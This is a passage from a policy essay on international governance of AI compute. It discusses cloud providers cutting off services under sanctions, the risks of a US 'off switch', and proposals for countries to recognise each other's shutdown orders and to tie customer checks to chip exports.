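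Once a model is published, people can copy it without training it again. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. Once people in many countries have copies, closing a provider cannot remove the model from circulation, but it can still reduce how many copies run at once. Someone who wants to run thousands of copies of a hacking model needs a lot of chips, and a cloud company can refuse to supply them. A few copies on privately owned machines would still be out of a cloud regulator's reach, and a few may be enough to cause some kinds of harm.

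### Customers who fear the off switch

A government that uses its companies to shut down services abroad also gives foreign customers a reason to leave those companies. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49%. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services a few days later. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had lost access to its own data and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within about a week, but by then Nayara had turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for email.

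The suspension shows that a sanction can take effect through a supplier even in a country that hasn't imposed it. An American company cut off Nayara, an Indian company, because of a European decision. Nayara runs about 8% of India's refining capacity, so Indian officials had good reason to worry about who else could lose service this way.

A similar case worried European institutions in 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The court nevertheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative.

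The order against Anthropic extended these worries to AI models. Four days later, Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, called the off switch an investment risk for Canadian provinces that were betting on data centres. The order covered two models and no hardware, so a Canadian site that rents chips to several developers would have kept most of its business, though one built around a single American model would have been in more trouble. Digital Journal, which published Hogg's article, also reported around then that French spies were dropping the American software company Palantir for fear of relying too much on the United States. That decision had its own history, so it is weak evidence of a reaction to the June order, but it reflects the same concern.

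Foreign customers who want to leave American providers would find it hard to do so. European companies had only about 15% of Europe's cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, and most of them would still need Nvidia chips to offer AI services. The United States could therefore probably use its power several more times before losing many customers. But each use would make it easier for a European or Canadian government to justify paying for a domestic supplier, and the American power would weaken as those suppliers grew.

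When customers leave American providers, the United States loses influence, but safety doesn't necessarily suffer. If a French hospital moves to a French cloud company that checks its customers, French regulators can supervise that company more easily than they could supervise Amazon. The danger is that customers will choose suppliers because they promise to ignore foreign regulators' orders, whatever the reason for them. Microsoft moved a little in this direction in April 2025, when it promised European customers that it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise is reassuring for a hospital, but a court challenge could also delay a justified emergency order.

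### Recognising each other's orders

Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing to carry out each other's shutdown orders. An EU regulation that has applied since 2022 already lets an authority in one member state order a hosting company in another to remove terrorist content within one hour. The host country's authority receives a copy of the order and has 72 hours to cancel it if it finds that the order seriously violates the regulation or fundamental rights.

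An agreement on compute could work similarly. Suppose an American judge approves an order to pause training on the 30,000-chip cluster in Malaysia. The provider would stop the job at once and keep the latest checkpoint, and a Malaysian authority would have 72 hours to confirm or cancel the order. A mistaken order would waste about $12 million in rent, which the government that issued it could agree to pay. The provider could also appeal the Malaysian authority's decision, whereas Mida's notice gave Speedmatrix no such decision to appeal.

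The main difficulty is trust. EU countries share a court and a charter of rights, but Malaysia and the United States do not. The June order came with no public evidence, so a foreign government that had agreed to enforce such orders might have unknowingly punished an American company's critics or competitors. The host country therefore needs a real right to refuse. But a government can use that right to protect a profitable local provider, so such an agreement would be most useful among countries that already cooperate on crime and least useful against the havens a reckless developer would choose.

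Adopting shared rules on customer checks would be less demanding for governments than obeying each other's orders. Access to chips could be the reward. In 2024 the United States opened a programme, described in *Export license exception expanded*, that approves foreign data centres in advance if they meet strict security requirements. Exporters can then supply them without a separate licence for each shipment. A similar scheme could require providers to check their customers and promise to disconnect a dangerous customer when a court in the host country agrees. Providers would accept these terms before buying the chips, which is fairer than imposing them later.

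If Washington alone decided who qualified, the scheme would revive the fear of an American off switch. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and other places essential to making chips helped set the terms, the scheme would be more credible and harder for any one of them to abandon during a trade dispute, but they would have to agree on far more than they do now.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes much further, proposing international monitoring and a common limit on training. That could in principle deal with a training run split across many countries, but it would need the cooperation of China, which opposes the existing American controls. According to Inquisitr, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in November that the controls disrupt supply chains and serve nobody's interests. China and the United States are unlikely to enforce each other's lists of forbidden customers.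 They might agree on something narrower, such as permanent contacts who can ask the other side to pause a system that is attacking computers in both countries. This is practical, since members of the main international treaty on cybercrime already keep contacts available day and night, though neither side would have to grant a request.
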